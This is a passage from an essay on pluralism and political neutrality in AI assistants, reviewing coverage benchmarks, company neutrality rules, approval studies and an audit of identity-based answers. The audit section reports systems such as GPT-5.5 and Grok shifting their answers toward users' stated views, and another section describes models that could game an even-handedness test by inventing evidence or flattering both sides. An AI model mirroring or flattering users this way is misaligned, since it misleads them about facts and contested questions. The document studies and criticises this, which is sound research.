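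| Reply | Views in the reply | Supported views among them | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for one position | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Short survey | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Everything the model can think of | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last reply shows why coverage is misleading on its own. It includes every supported position, but a resident would have to find them among sixteen that nobody holds.

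The formulas don't solve the flat-earth problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a supported view. If the only supported answer about the Earth's shape is "round", the reply "it's round" scores 1 for both coverage and validity. If "flat" also counts as supported, the same reply gets 0.5 for coverage, and a reply that presents both answers gets full marks. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that the result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible.

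Coverage also depends on how finely one divides the views. A reply that covers one of two views has a coverage of 1/2. If a researcher splits the missing view into a utilitarian version and a religious version, the same reply's coverage drops to 1/3. Ganeri's states avoid this weakness, because splitting a standpoint into two that agree about p doesn't change the state of p. "Some standpoint denies p" is true whether one standpoint denies p or two do.

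### The Overton benchmark

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let participants supply the views. They recruited a group of Americans that matched the national population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. The version published in 2026 includes 1,208 participants and 28,992 ratings. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political, on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty, and the rest were about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?"

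Each participant took three questions. For each one, she wrote down her own view, rated eight models' replies from 1 (her perspective was "not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"), and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions. These are the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions:

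| Model | All questions | All questions, larger groups count for more | Political questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
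| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Newer models have since replaced all eight, and most of the differences in the first column are too small to be meaningful; only Gemma 3 scored significantly below average. The low scores are more striking. On gun control, seven models covered none of the six viewpoints, and o4-mini covered two, which about two-thirds of the participants held. Even if a viewpoint counts as covered when *any* of the eight models covered it, the total is only 0.69.

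The ratings measure whether people felt represented, so they don't show that the models left out most of what people think. A gun owner might give a 2 to a reply that states his position accurately in the fourth of six bullet points. A reply that argues for one position can please that position's supporters more than a fair summary of all the positions would. This may partly explain why o4-mini scored highest on the political questions even though people in an earlier study had rated it the second most politically slanted model.

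The viewpoints are also less distinct than the scores suggest. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group, but also of 49% of those from other groups. Some groups were tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and on universal basic income, three models covered only one of the six viewpoints, one held by 1.7% of participants, or a single person. The main score gives that person's view as much weight as one that dozens of people share.

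Sorensen and colleagues suggested a second round of polling, or a minimum level of support, to filter out unreasonable answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count every group. One of their 60 questions asks for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true. If a participant had answered that the Earth is flat and nobody else had voted as he did, he could have been counted as a group of his own, and a model would have lost coverage for leaving out his view.

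### How well an automated judge predicts the ratings

Surveys like this are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the participants. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro what a participant had written and her ratings of seven replies to a political question, then asked it to predict her rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 points for simply using the average of her other seven ratings, so the model added very little.

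They report a much more impressive figure for whole models, a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. But they calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with automated ones and ranking all eight models again. Seven of the eight scores in each ranking still came from people, so close agreement was almost certain.

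The correlation between the automated and human rankings of the eight models is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh with the participants and first with the judge. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. Three of the judge's top four models were also in the participants' top four, compared with an average of two if the models were chosen at random. A developer could use the judge to drop the weakest of many candidates, but not to decide which of two good models is more pluralistic.

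### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several views even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Fu and colleagues started from about 30,000 social situations, each with at least five different views that language models had written and people had reviewed.

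A reply could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the listed views, up to 0.3 for not repeating itself and up to 0.2 for following a set format. The scoring program paired the views in the reply with the listed ones, one to one, so a single vague sentence could not count as several views. Without the small reward for not repeating, the model's replies kept getting longer, because padding raised the chance of matching another listed view.

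Fu and colleagues tested the models on further situations from their own data, where the score measures how strongly a reply implies the listed views, out of 100. They also used the Overton benchmark with an automated judge:

| Model | Their own test | Overton benchmark, changed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.44 |

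The training clearly helped, and a model with 8 billion parameters performed nearly as well as a much larger one. But its lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on questions from outside its own data, so part of the gain on the first test probably came from learning how views are worded in that data.

The second column is not comparable with the human scores because Fu and colleagues told the judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matched the person's view, rather than asking whether she would feel that the whole reply represented her. The changed question is arguably better for a survey of views, since no honest survey can read like every reader's own opinion.

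The reward measures coverage but not validity, in Wu and Bodhwani's terms. A model is not penalized for adding a view that nobody holds, as long as the view differs from the others in the reply. If the list for some question contained a flat-earth view, the training would reward the model for including it. The listed views also come from language models, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these views may lean towards the values of majority groups.

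### Five tests for admitting a view

Philosophers of education have worked on this problem for longer, because teachers have to decide which questions to present as open. In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed that a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Michael Hand defended this "epistemic criterion" in 2008. He argued that schools exist partly to teach children to think rationally, and that a teacher who presents a settled question as open hides how strong the evidence is. One rival, the behavioural criterion, counts a question as controversial whenever people in fact disagree about it, which would make the shape of the Earth controversial.

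Wikipedia's editors decide which views to include using a rule of "due weight". An article should represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, not their popularity with the public. If a significant minority holds a view, an editor should find it easy to name prominent people who hold it. A view with almost no such support doesn't belong in any article, except perhaps one about the view itself. The rule gives the example of the article on the Earth, which doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth.

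Here is how two claims fare under five possible tests:

| Test | "Humans are not warming the climate" | "Eating farmed animals is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Passes | Passes |
| Expert support | Fails | Passes, if moral philosophers count as experts |
| Public support | Passes in the United States | Depends on the threshold |
| Epistemic criterion | Fails | Passes |
| Due weight | Little or no space in an article on the climate | Passes as a minority view |

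Consistency is too weak a test to use alone, and public support gives the wrong result on climate. The other three tests give the same results for both claims, but they sometimes differ. In the early 1980s, the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers had almost no expert support, so an assistant that counted experts would have left it out. An assistant using the epistemic criterion would have included it as soon as Marshall and Warren had decent evidence.

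Minority moral views are harder to judge. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, arguing that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Their fellow Quakers found the matter too weighty to decide and set it aside. A test of public support would have excluded the protest, and so would due weight, since few respected authors of the time agreed with it. The epistemic criterion should have admitted it, because the argument was good, but most colonists with the authority to apply that criterion would probably have applied it wrongly.

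The main weakness of the epistemic criterion is that whoever applies it has to judge the arguments, and people who disagree about a moral question often disagree about which arguments are good. Hand himself argued in 2007 that schools should not teach the morality of homosexuality as controversial, because the arguments that homosexuality is wrong all fail. A Catholic philosopher who accepts one of those arguments would apply the same criterion and reach the opposite result. An assistant that used the criterion would rely on leanings from its training, much like Ganeri's doctrinalist.

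Still, the epistemic criterion is the right one, because it picks out the questions for which Ganeri's stipulation is roughly true, that an impartial observer cannot tell which standpoint is correct. Counting experts or reliable sources is a way to estimate whether a question is of this kind without judging every argument. It works well where the experts have tested their claims against evidence and less well where they have only argued with one another.

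There is also a case for setting a lower bar for moral views. A reader can weigh the Germantown argument for herself, but she can't check the temperature record and has to trust the assistant's account of it. Including a weak moral argument therefore does less harm than including a false empirical claim. A lower bar would also let in some ugly views, such as defences of slavery, but many of these depend on false claims about the people enslaved, and an assistant can exclude them for that reason.

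### False balance

Even with a good admission test, a reply can create false balance by giving the right views the wrong weight. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, whom the *Roadmap* cites on this point, studied American newspaper articles on global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. The journalists were following a professional norm of fairness, but their readers got a false idea of what scientists thought.

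Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. This works for an empirical question if the support comes from evidence, or from people who have studied the question. For example, learning that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of climate change gives a user good reason to believe it. The number of people who hold a moral view is a much weaker guide to whether it is right. Most people eat meat, but that is a poor reason to think that eating meat is right, and an assistant that mentioned it beside the arguments might seem to be offering it as a reason.

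Many disputes involve both contested and settled questions. People disagree about whether a country should tax carbon emissions, for example, but it is settled that emissions warm the planet. Some opponents of the tax deny the warming, while others accept it and think the tax would hurt poor households. An assistant should admit the objection about poor households and leave out the denial of warming. If it treated all opponents as one standpoint, it would either spread a false claim or leave out a serious objection.

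An assistant can also sort standpoints by adding to each one the list of well-established findings that helped to combine facts with moral principles, then checking for consistency. The flat-earth standpoint then contains both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", so it fails. The standpoint of the opponent who denies the warming also fails until someone removes the denial. What remains may be the objection about poor households. Utilitarianism and strict contractarianism both pass, because no finding contradicts either view of what people owe to animals.

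The result of the test then depends on which findings are on the list. If doctors in 1982 had included "stress and excess acid cause stomach ulcers", Marshall and Warren's bacterial theory would have failed. The list should therefore be short and open to challenge. A list of findings is still easier to defend than a list of acceptable opinions, because critics can examine the evidence for each finding.

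Whether to admit a standpoint also depends on what the user asked. A reply about the Earth's shape should leave out the flat-earth view, but a user who asks why some people believe the Earth is flat should get an accurate account of their reasons and of what is wrong with those reasons.

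## The neutrality rules that AI companies use

The company that makes an assistant usually decides which standpoints it admits. The largest companies have written rules for disputed topics, and since 2025 the US government has had rules for the models it buys. Each of these rules determines when an assistant may assert something without a qualifier, though none mentions Jain or Buddhist logic.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

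OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version sorts questions by subject (OpenAI, 2025). On a factual question such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental human rights, so the assistant should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

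When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each. It should divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. For example, in 1982 the bacterial theory of ulcers had decent evidence but almost no acceptance.

The same version bars the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by refusing to discuss controversial topics. The objective point of view is only a default, so a user can ask for a one-sided essay, and a business that builds on the model can give it a point of view. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises not to use system messages (hidden instructions that come before the conversation) to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself.

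OpenAI has revised the document several times since. An August 2026 update, listed in its *Model Release Notes*, clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, like the one in the question about the midnight ferry. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old, so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show how to handle hard cases. The same is true of the older text's examples about the flat Earth and genocide.

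### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who must serve people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks for Claude's opinion, Claude may decline to share it while admitting to having one.

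This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution's example is the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly even if some users dislike the answer, and Anthropic explicitly rules out false balance.

OpenAI's 2025 text treated a moral question as open unless it concerned fundamental rights. Anthropic's test depends on whether reasonable people disagree, not on whether the subject is moral. This makes it closer to the epistemic criterion that Hand defended for schools, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to decide who is reasonable.

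### The federal procurement order

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. One of its two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". Belnap marked incomplete information n and contradictory information b. A model could comply by answering "this is uncertain" in both cases, which would hide the difference between them.

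The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt asks for them or the user can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the disclosure requirement by publishing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to give users a way to report violations.

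The exception would allow an assistant to answer from a named standpoint. The main rule is less even-handed, because its only example of a dogma is one that conservatives oppose. The order lists unconscious bias among the ideas behind DEI, but whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question. Under the truth-seeking principle, an assistant would answer that question from the evidence, but the neutrality principle gives vendors a reason to avoid the subject.

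### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic published an automated test of whether a model helps both sides of a political dispute equally well. Each item is a pair of requests on one topic from opposing perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story.

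The model answers the two requests separately. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then grades the replies on three measures. Even-handedness is whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second measure is whether the replies acknowledge opposing perspectives, for instance with a counterargument or a caveat. The third is how often the model refuses. These were the results for six models from 2025:

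| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four as equally even-handed. The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, while Claude ran with one that told it to be even-handed. Anthropic finds that a system prompt can make a substantial difference. But Gemini came first without one, so the missing prompt may not explain GPT-5's lower score.

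Having Claude grade Claude's replies seems to matter little. When GPT-5 graded the same replies, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. However, two models can still miss the same problems, and their agreement would not reveal this.

### Equal treatment and accuracy

Suppose one user asks a model for the case for raising the minimum wage and another asks for the case against. The model invents a study to support each side, and the two replies are equally long, detailed and confident. The pair would receive the highest score for even-handedness even though both replies are false.

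The test can also penalise accuracy. If one user asks for evidence that childhood vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, an accurate model will tell the first user that there is hardly any and give the second a great deal. The grader checks whether the two replies offer similarly strong evidence, so the accurate model loses marks, and a model that invented evidence for the first user would gain them. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but this test doesn't measure it, because it compares the replies with each other and not with the facts.

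A model can also score well by telling everyone what they want to hear, since its replies match if it agrees as warmly with conservatives as with liberals. The second measure partly guards against this, because a flattering reply is likely to leave out the other side. But fewer than half of any model's replies mentioned opposing views, and the right figure is hard to determine because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments.

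### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue, partly from political philosophy, that no AI system can achieve it. Any idea of neutrality involves endorsing values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. A moderate view between left and right is also a political position, so the spectrum has no neutral point. Inaction isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a system was neutral, also because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

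The other obstacles to neutrality are technical. People's biases enter a model through its training data and the ratings that shape its replies. Because a model's output is partly random, even a model that is neutral on average could give a particular user a biased reply.

The first two philosophical points are right, but they prove less than the paper's title suggests. They show that no reply is neutral among all views, including views about whether neutrality is good. Non-one-sidedness had the same limit, since the Jains could not treat its denial as an equal. A football referee can still be neutral between two teams without being neutral about whether the game should have rules. Fisher and colleagues concede something like this when they allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. The point about inaction counts against refusals more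 than against surveys of views. The last point is the weakest, since researchers can estimate effects they can't know exactly.

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that companies should give up. They propose eight approximations, each with costs:

| Level | Approximation | What the system does | One cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Refusal | Declines to answer | May keep people from learning their rights |
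| One reply | Avoidance | Gives related information instead | Confuses users |
| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | Gives all the reasonable views | Someone has to define "reasonable" |
| One reply | Output transparency | Gives a biased answer and labels the bias | The answer can still do harm |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Replies the same way to everyone | Ignores what a particular user needs |
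| One system | Reflective neutrality | Adopts each user's own bias | Reinforces that bias |
| One system | System transparency | Comes with documents about its biases | People who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Competes with systems that have other biases | Most current models lean the same way |

An assistant can combine reasonable pluralism with output transparency by naming the standpoint behind each answer. In Fisher and colleagues' notation, reasonable pluralism gives a set of viewpoints {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ}, and output transparency attaches to an answer *y*ᵢ a description of its bias, *b*(*i*). Together they give the pairs (*y*₁, *b*(1)), …, (*y*ₘ, *b*(*m*)). Fisher and colleagues don't list this combination, but their scheme allows it. The descriptions reduce one drawback of pluralism, that a bare list of opinions makes them all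 look equally well supported.

Uniform neutrality requires a model *M* to give about the same reply to a question *x* whether it has facts *K* or facts *L* about the user, written *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*). Fisher and colleagues say this approximation of neutrality offers usefulness, safety, clarity and fairness, but not user agency. They credit no other approximation with more than three of these five qualities. But a model that told every user to vote for the same party would also satisfy the formula.

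Reflective neutrality requires the opposite, that the reply change with the user. If both count as approximations of neutrality, calling an assistant neutral is not very informative until its maker specifies which kind.

### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, pick one kind of neutrality and measure it. To explain what neutrality is for, they compare an AI system that many people use to a mediator, who has to be neutral because otherwise one side stops trusting the process. They think the AI system should likewise keep the trust of people who disagree.

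Suppose two groups take opposite sides on an issue, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be their average approval of a reply, from 0 to 1. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply gets more approval from one group without getting less from the other. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Stray and colleagues call this point maximum equal approval.

To test the idea, they chose 20 American issues that turn on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply for each side and a "balanced" reply, with a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging the tradeoffs. That made 1,600 replies. The 7,434 American participants each stated their own position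 on four issues and read one reply about each. They rated each reply on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The average approval scores were:

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
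| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's row shows why the definition has to include the frontier. Its gap is as small as the balanced reply's, but both sides liked the balanced reply better. The balanced reply was the point of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other reply was that point on more than 15%. On average, each side's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced reply than for a reply on its own side.

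This is encouraging, but Stray and colleagues overstate it when they call approval on both sides high. On their scale, 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 is "agree". Every issue had a reply that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to the midpoint than to "agree". Some issues were also harder than the averages suggest. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when a balanced reply replaced one on their side, and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police budgets. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote that vouchers have no second side to consider because their supporters are wrong.

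The fairness ratings are a problem for the theory. Participants rated a balanced reply about as fair as one that argued only their own side, with the balanced reply scoring at most 2% lower. Approval seems to measure how much people like a reply, and it is evidence of neutrality only because the definition requires approval from both sides.

The definition also depends on who is in the two groups. In Pennsylvania in 1688, a reply about slavery that slaveholders and the Germantown settlers approved of equally would have been too favorable to slavery. Approval also doesn't test accuracy. Stray and colleagues suggest that scrutiny from each side will encourage factual accuracy. This is plausible when one side knows the facts and resents an error, but scrutiny would not catch a mistake that both sides share. They limited the study to disputes over values and left factual controversies and other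 countries to later work.

### The identity audit

Balanced approval applies to a single reply that everybody sees, but assistants talk to people one at a time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether they tell different people different things. Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems. The users either revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk or, for comparison, revealed no view. They then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

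Two language models scored the answers. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. On climate change, 10 means the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans.

| System | Abortion: answers with no position | Abortion: lowest and highest average by type of user | Climate: strong sceptics | Climate: users who strongly accept the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
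| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | few answers, mostly moderate | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | no answers | 9.47 | 10.00 |

On climate change, five of the six systems gave nearly the same answer to all users when they took a position, although Gemma took none in almost half of its replies to sceptics. The sixth, Grok, averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing but 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

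The systems differed much more on abortion. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position and shifted it towards the user's view, telling strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offering strong conservatives a compromise. This fits poorly with OpenAI's instruction not to take a stance on moral questions, especially as GPT-5.5 also answered 98% of the time when the user had revealed nothing. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of those to everyone else. Grok's positions were conservative on average, and more so when the user was conservative. Grok was also the only system whose answers about gun control followed the user's view of abortion, although the user had not mentioned gun control before.

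Every system moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so restraint doesn't come from an inability to adapt. It also doesn't always last the whole conversation. DeepSeek and Mistral took no position in most of their direct answers on abortion, but they had already agreed with users during the small talk.

An average score would hide most of this. If a refusal counts as 5, the middle of the scale, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But Grok 3 moved towards both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives.

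Timoneda's "refusals" include replies that describe both sides without endorsing either. Claude's 92% refusal rate is therefore compatible with the 3% and 5% that Anthropic measured for older models, because Anthropic counted only replies that declined the request. GPT-5.4's balanced replies, which did best in the approval study, would mostly count as refusals by Timoneda's definition. So would the reply "wrong according to utilitarianism, not wrong according to strict contractarianism".

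The figures for cautious systems are based on few answers. Claude took a position on abortion only 65 times, and its movement towards the user disappears under a stricter statistical check. The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested, though the main results hold with either judge alone. Timoneda accessed the closed models through their APIs, which don't normally add the instructions used in the companies' own apps, so ChatGPT or Claude's app might behave differently.

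### Mirroring and labelled standpoints

A liberal who asks GPT-5.5 about abortion reads that it should be legal in nearly all cases, while a conservative reads that it should be legal in some. These replies may resemble the Jain method because they depend on a point of view, but they lack the *syāt* that would tell readers the answer has been fitted to a particular view.

Swapping replies between users shows how the two methods differ. The labelled reply "On a view that puts the woman's control of her body first, abortion should be legal in nearly all cases" is as true for a conservative reader as for a liberal one. But if a conservative reads the liberal's mirrored reply, "abortion should be legal in nearly all cases", it contradicts the one the assistant would have given her. No single user can notice this contradiction, because each sees only one conversation.

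Fisher and colleagues named reflective neutrality after the way therapists repeat a patient's thought to stay neutral. The comparison fits labels better than mirroring, because a therapist who replies "So you feel that your brother let you down" attributes the thought to the patient. A mirroring assistant would assert the thought itself by replying "Your brother let you down".

The user must also have asked for the label or be able to reject it. If an assistant guessed that a user was Catholic and gave her only Catholic arguments, each correctly labelled, it would never contradict itself, but it would keep the other arguments from her. The federal exception for judgments the user's prompt asks for is vague on this point, since a user who mentions her views has not asked to hear them repeated. OpenAI's current Spec may raise the same question because, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI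 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's preferences. An assistant can harmlessly use a remembered diet to suggest a recipe, but it would be mirroring the user if it used that diet to decide what to say about the ethics of meat.

### What each rule asks for

No company has adopted standpoint-indexed answers as its rule. Compared with the existing rules, they would ask an assistant for the following:

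| Rule | What to say on a contested question | What to withhold | What counts as settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 text) | Context, and the strongest arguments for each significant view | A stance on most moral questions | Claims with strong scientific support, and the wrongness of fundamental rights violations |
| Claude's constitution | Balanced information in neutral words | Unrequested opinions | Claims with clear evidence |
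| Federal order | Truthful information, with uncertainty acknowledged | Partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them | Historical and scientific facts |
| Balanced approval | Whatever both sides approve of most equally, on the frontier | Anything that would please one side more but widen the gap in approval | Nothing, since it applies only to disputes over values |
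| Standpoint-indexed answer | What follows from each named standpoint | A verdict without an index | Nothing, unless someone adds a list of findings |

Under the first three rules and the indexed answer, the assistant withholds its own verdict on most contested moral questions. They differ in how much the user learns about other people's verdicts. An assistant could follow OpenAI's instruction on euthanasia by listing the countries that allow it and the religions that forbid it. Such a list is useful but gives no reason for or against euthanasia. An indexed answer must include the premise behind a verdict, such as that people may decide when their own lives end. OpenAI's further instruction to give the strongest arguments also requires this. Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's view in terms that its supporters would recognise and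 support. This test would be a good check on the commitment principle in Ganeri's system, which attributes to people conclusions they may reject.

Companies' rules handle settled questions better than Ganeri's axioms do. OpenAI and Anthropic both let an assistant say that the Earth is round without a qualifier, while Ganeri's axioms never allow a plain assertion, even if every standpoint agrees. OpenAI also treats some moral questions as settled, though it has no scientific evidence to cite for them. Adding established findings to every standpoint would remove many defences of slavery, but not one that accepts all the facts and denies that everyone's interests count. An assistant therefore has to take a moral position to say that slavery is wrong without tying the claim to a standpoint, and OpenAI was right to have it do so.

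## An empirical and a moral question answered by each method

The methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same questions. "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" is an empirical question that economists have argued about for decades. "Is it wrong to help a terminally ill adult to die?" is a moral question, on which people can disagree even when they agree about the facts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the truth values and sample replies below are made up for illustration.

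### Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?

*Employment effects of minimum wages*, David Neumark's review for IZA World of Labor, sets out two answers from economic theory. In a competitive labour market, a higher minimum wage reduces employment because employers replace some workers with machines and sell less as their prices rise. But an employer with power over wages, which economists call monopsony, may leave a job vacant because attracting one more worker would mean raising everyone's pay. A minimum wage fixes that pay in advance, so it can sometimes increase employment.

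The evidence is divided too. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but 30 states have raised their own minimums since 2013. Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* compares these states with the 20 that stayed at $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown 7.7% more in the states with increases. Restaurant jobs per resident had grown 0.3% more, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. A comparison of neighbouring counties across state borders gave a similar result, with 4.2% more pay and 0.5% fewer jobs.

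Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalysed two influential studies that had found little or no job loss. They generally found losses, especially in restaurants. One of their objections is to dividing jobs by population, which they found tends to fall when minimum wages rise. If a state loses 2% of its jobs and 2% of its residents, jobs per resident stay the same. Dube's comparison uses jobs per resident, so the objection may apply to it too. But the ratio is the better measure if people are leaving for another reason, such as high rents, and taking their restaurant spending with them.

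Specifying which workers are affected removes part of the disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *The New Consensus on the Minimum Wage* (2025) quotes a paper by Clemens, Gentry and Meer, who found that large minimum wage increases reduce employment among people with severe disabilities but not among most other people. "For some workers yes, for most no" could then be a complete answer. This distinction doesn't reconcile Dube with Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, though, because they disagree about the same industry in the same country.

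Economists also disagree about what counts as a yes. In 2021 the Clark Center asked a panel whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. According to FEE, a free-market advocacy group, 45% agreed, 14% disagreed and 33% were unsure. Panellist Abhijit Banerjee asked whether a 1% fall in employment would count as a yes if wages doubled. Judith Chevalier pointed out that no study can rule out *some* effect. Daron Acemoglu thought small increases had not eliminated many jobs but didn't know what $15 would do.

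The reviews of the research are less opposed than they look, for the same reason. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a count by Neumark and Peter Shirley in which 79.3% of American studies found a negative effect on jobs. In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) measured the size of the effect by dividing the percentage change in jobs by the percentage change in average pay. The median of 72 published studies was −0.13, so a 10% rise in pay would reduce jobs by about 1.3%. Most estimates can be both negative and small. Neumark objects to averaging studies of unequal quality, and his review reports that 28 of the 33 most credible studies in an earlier survey pointed to job losses.

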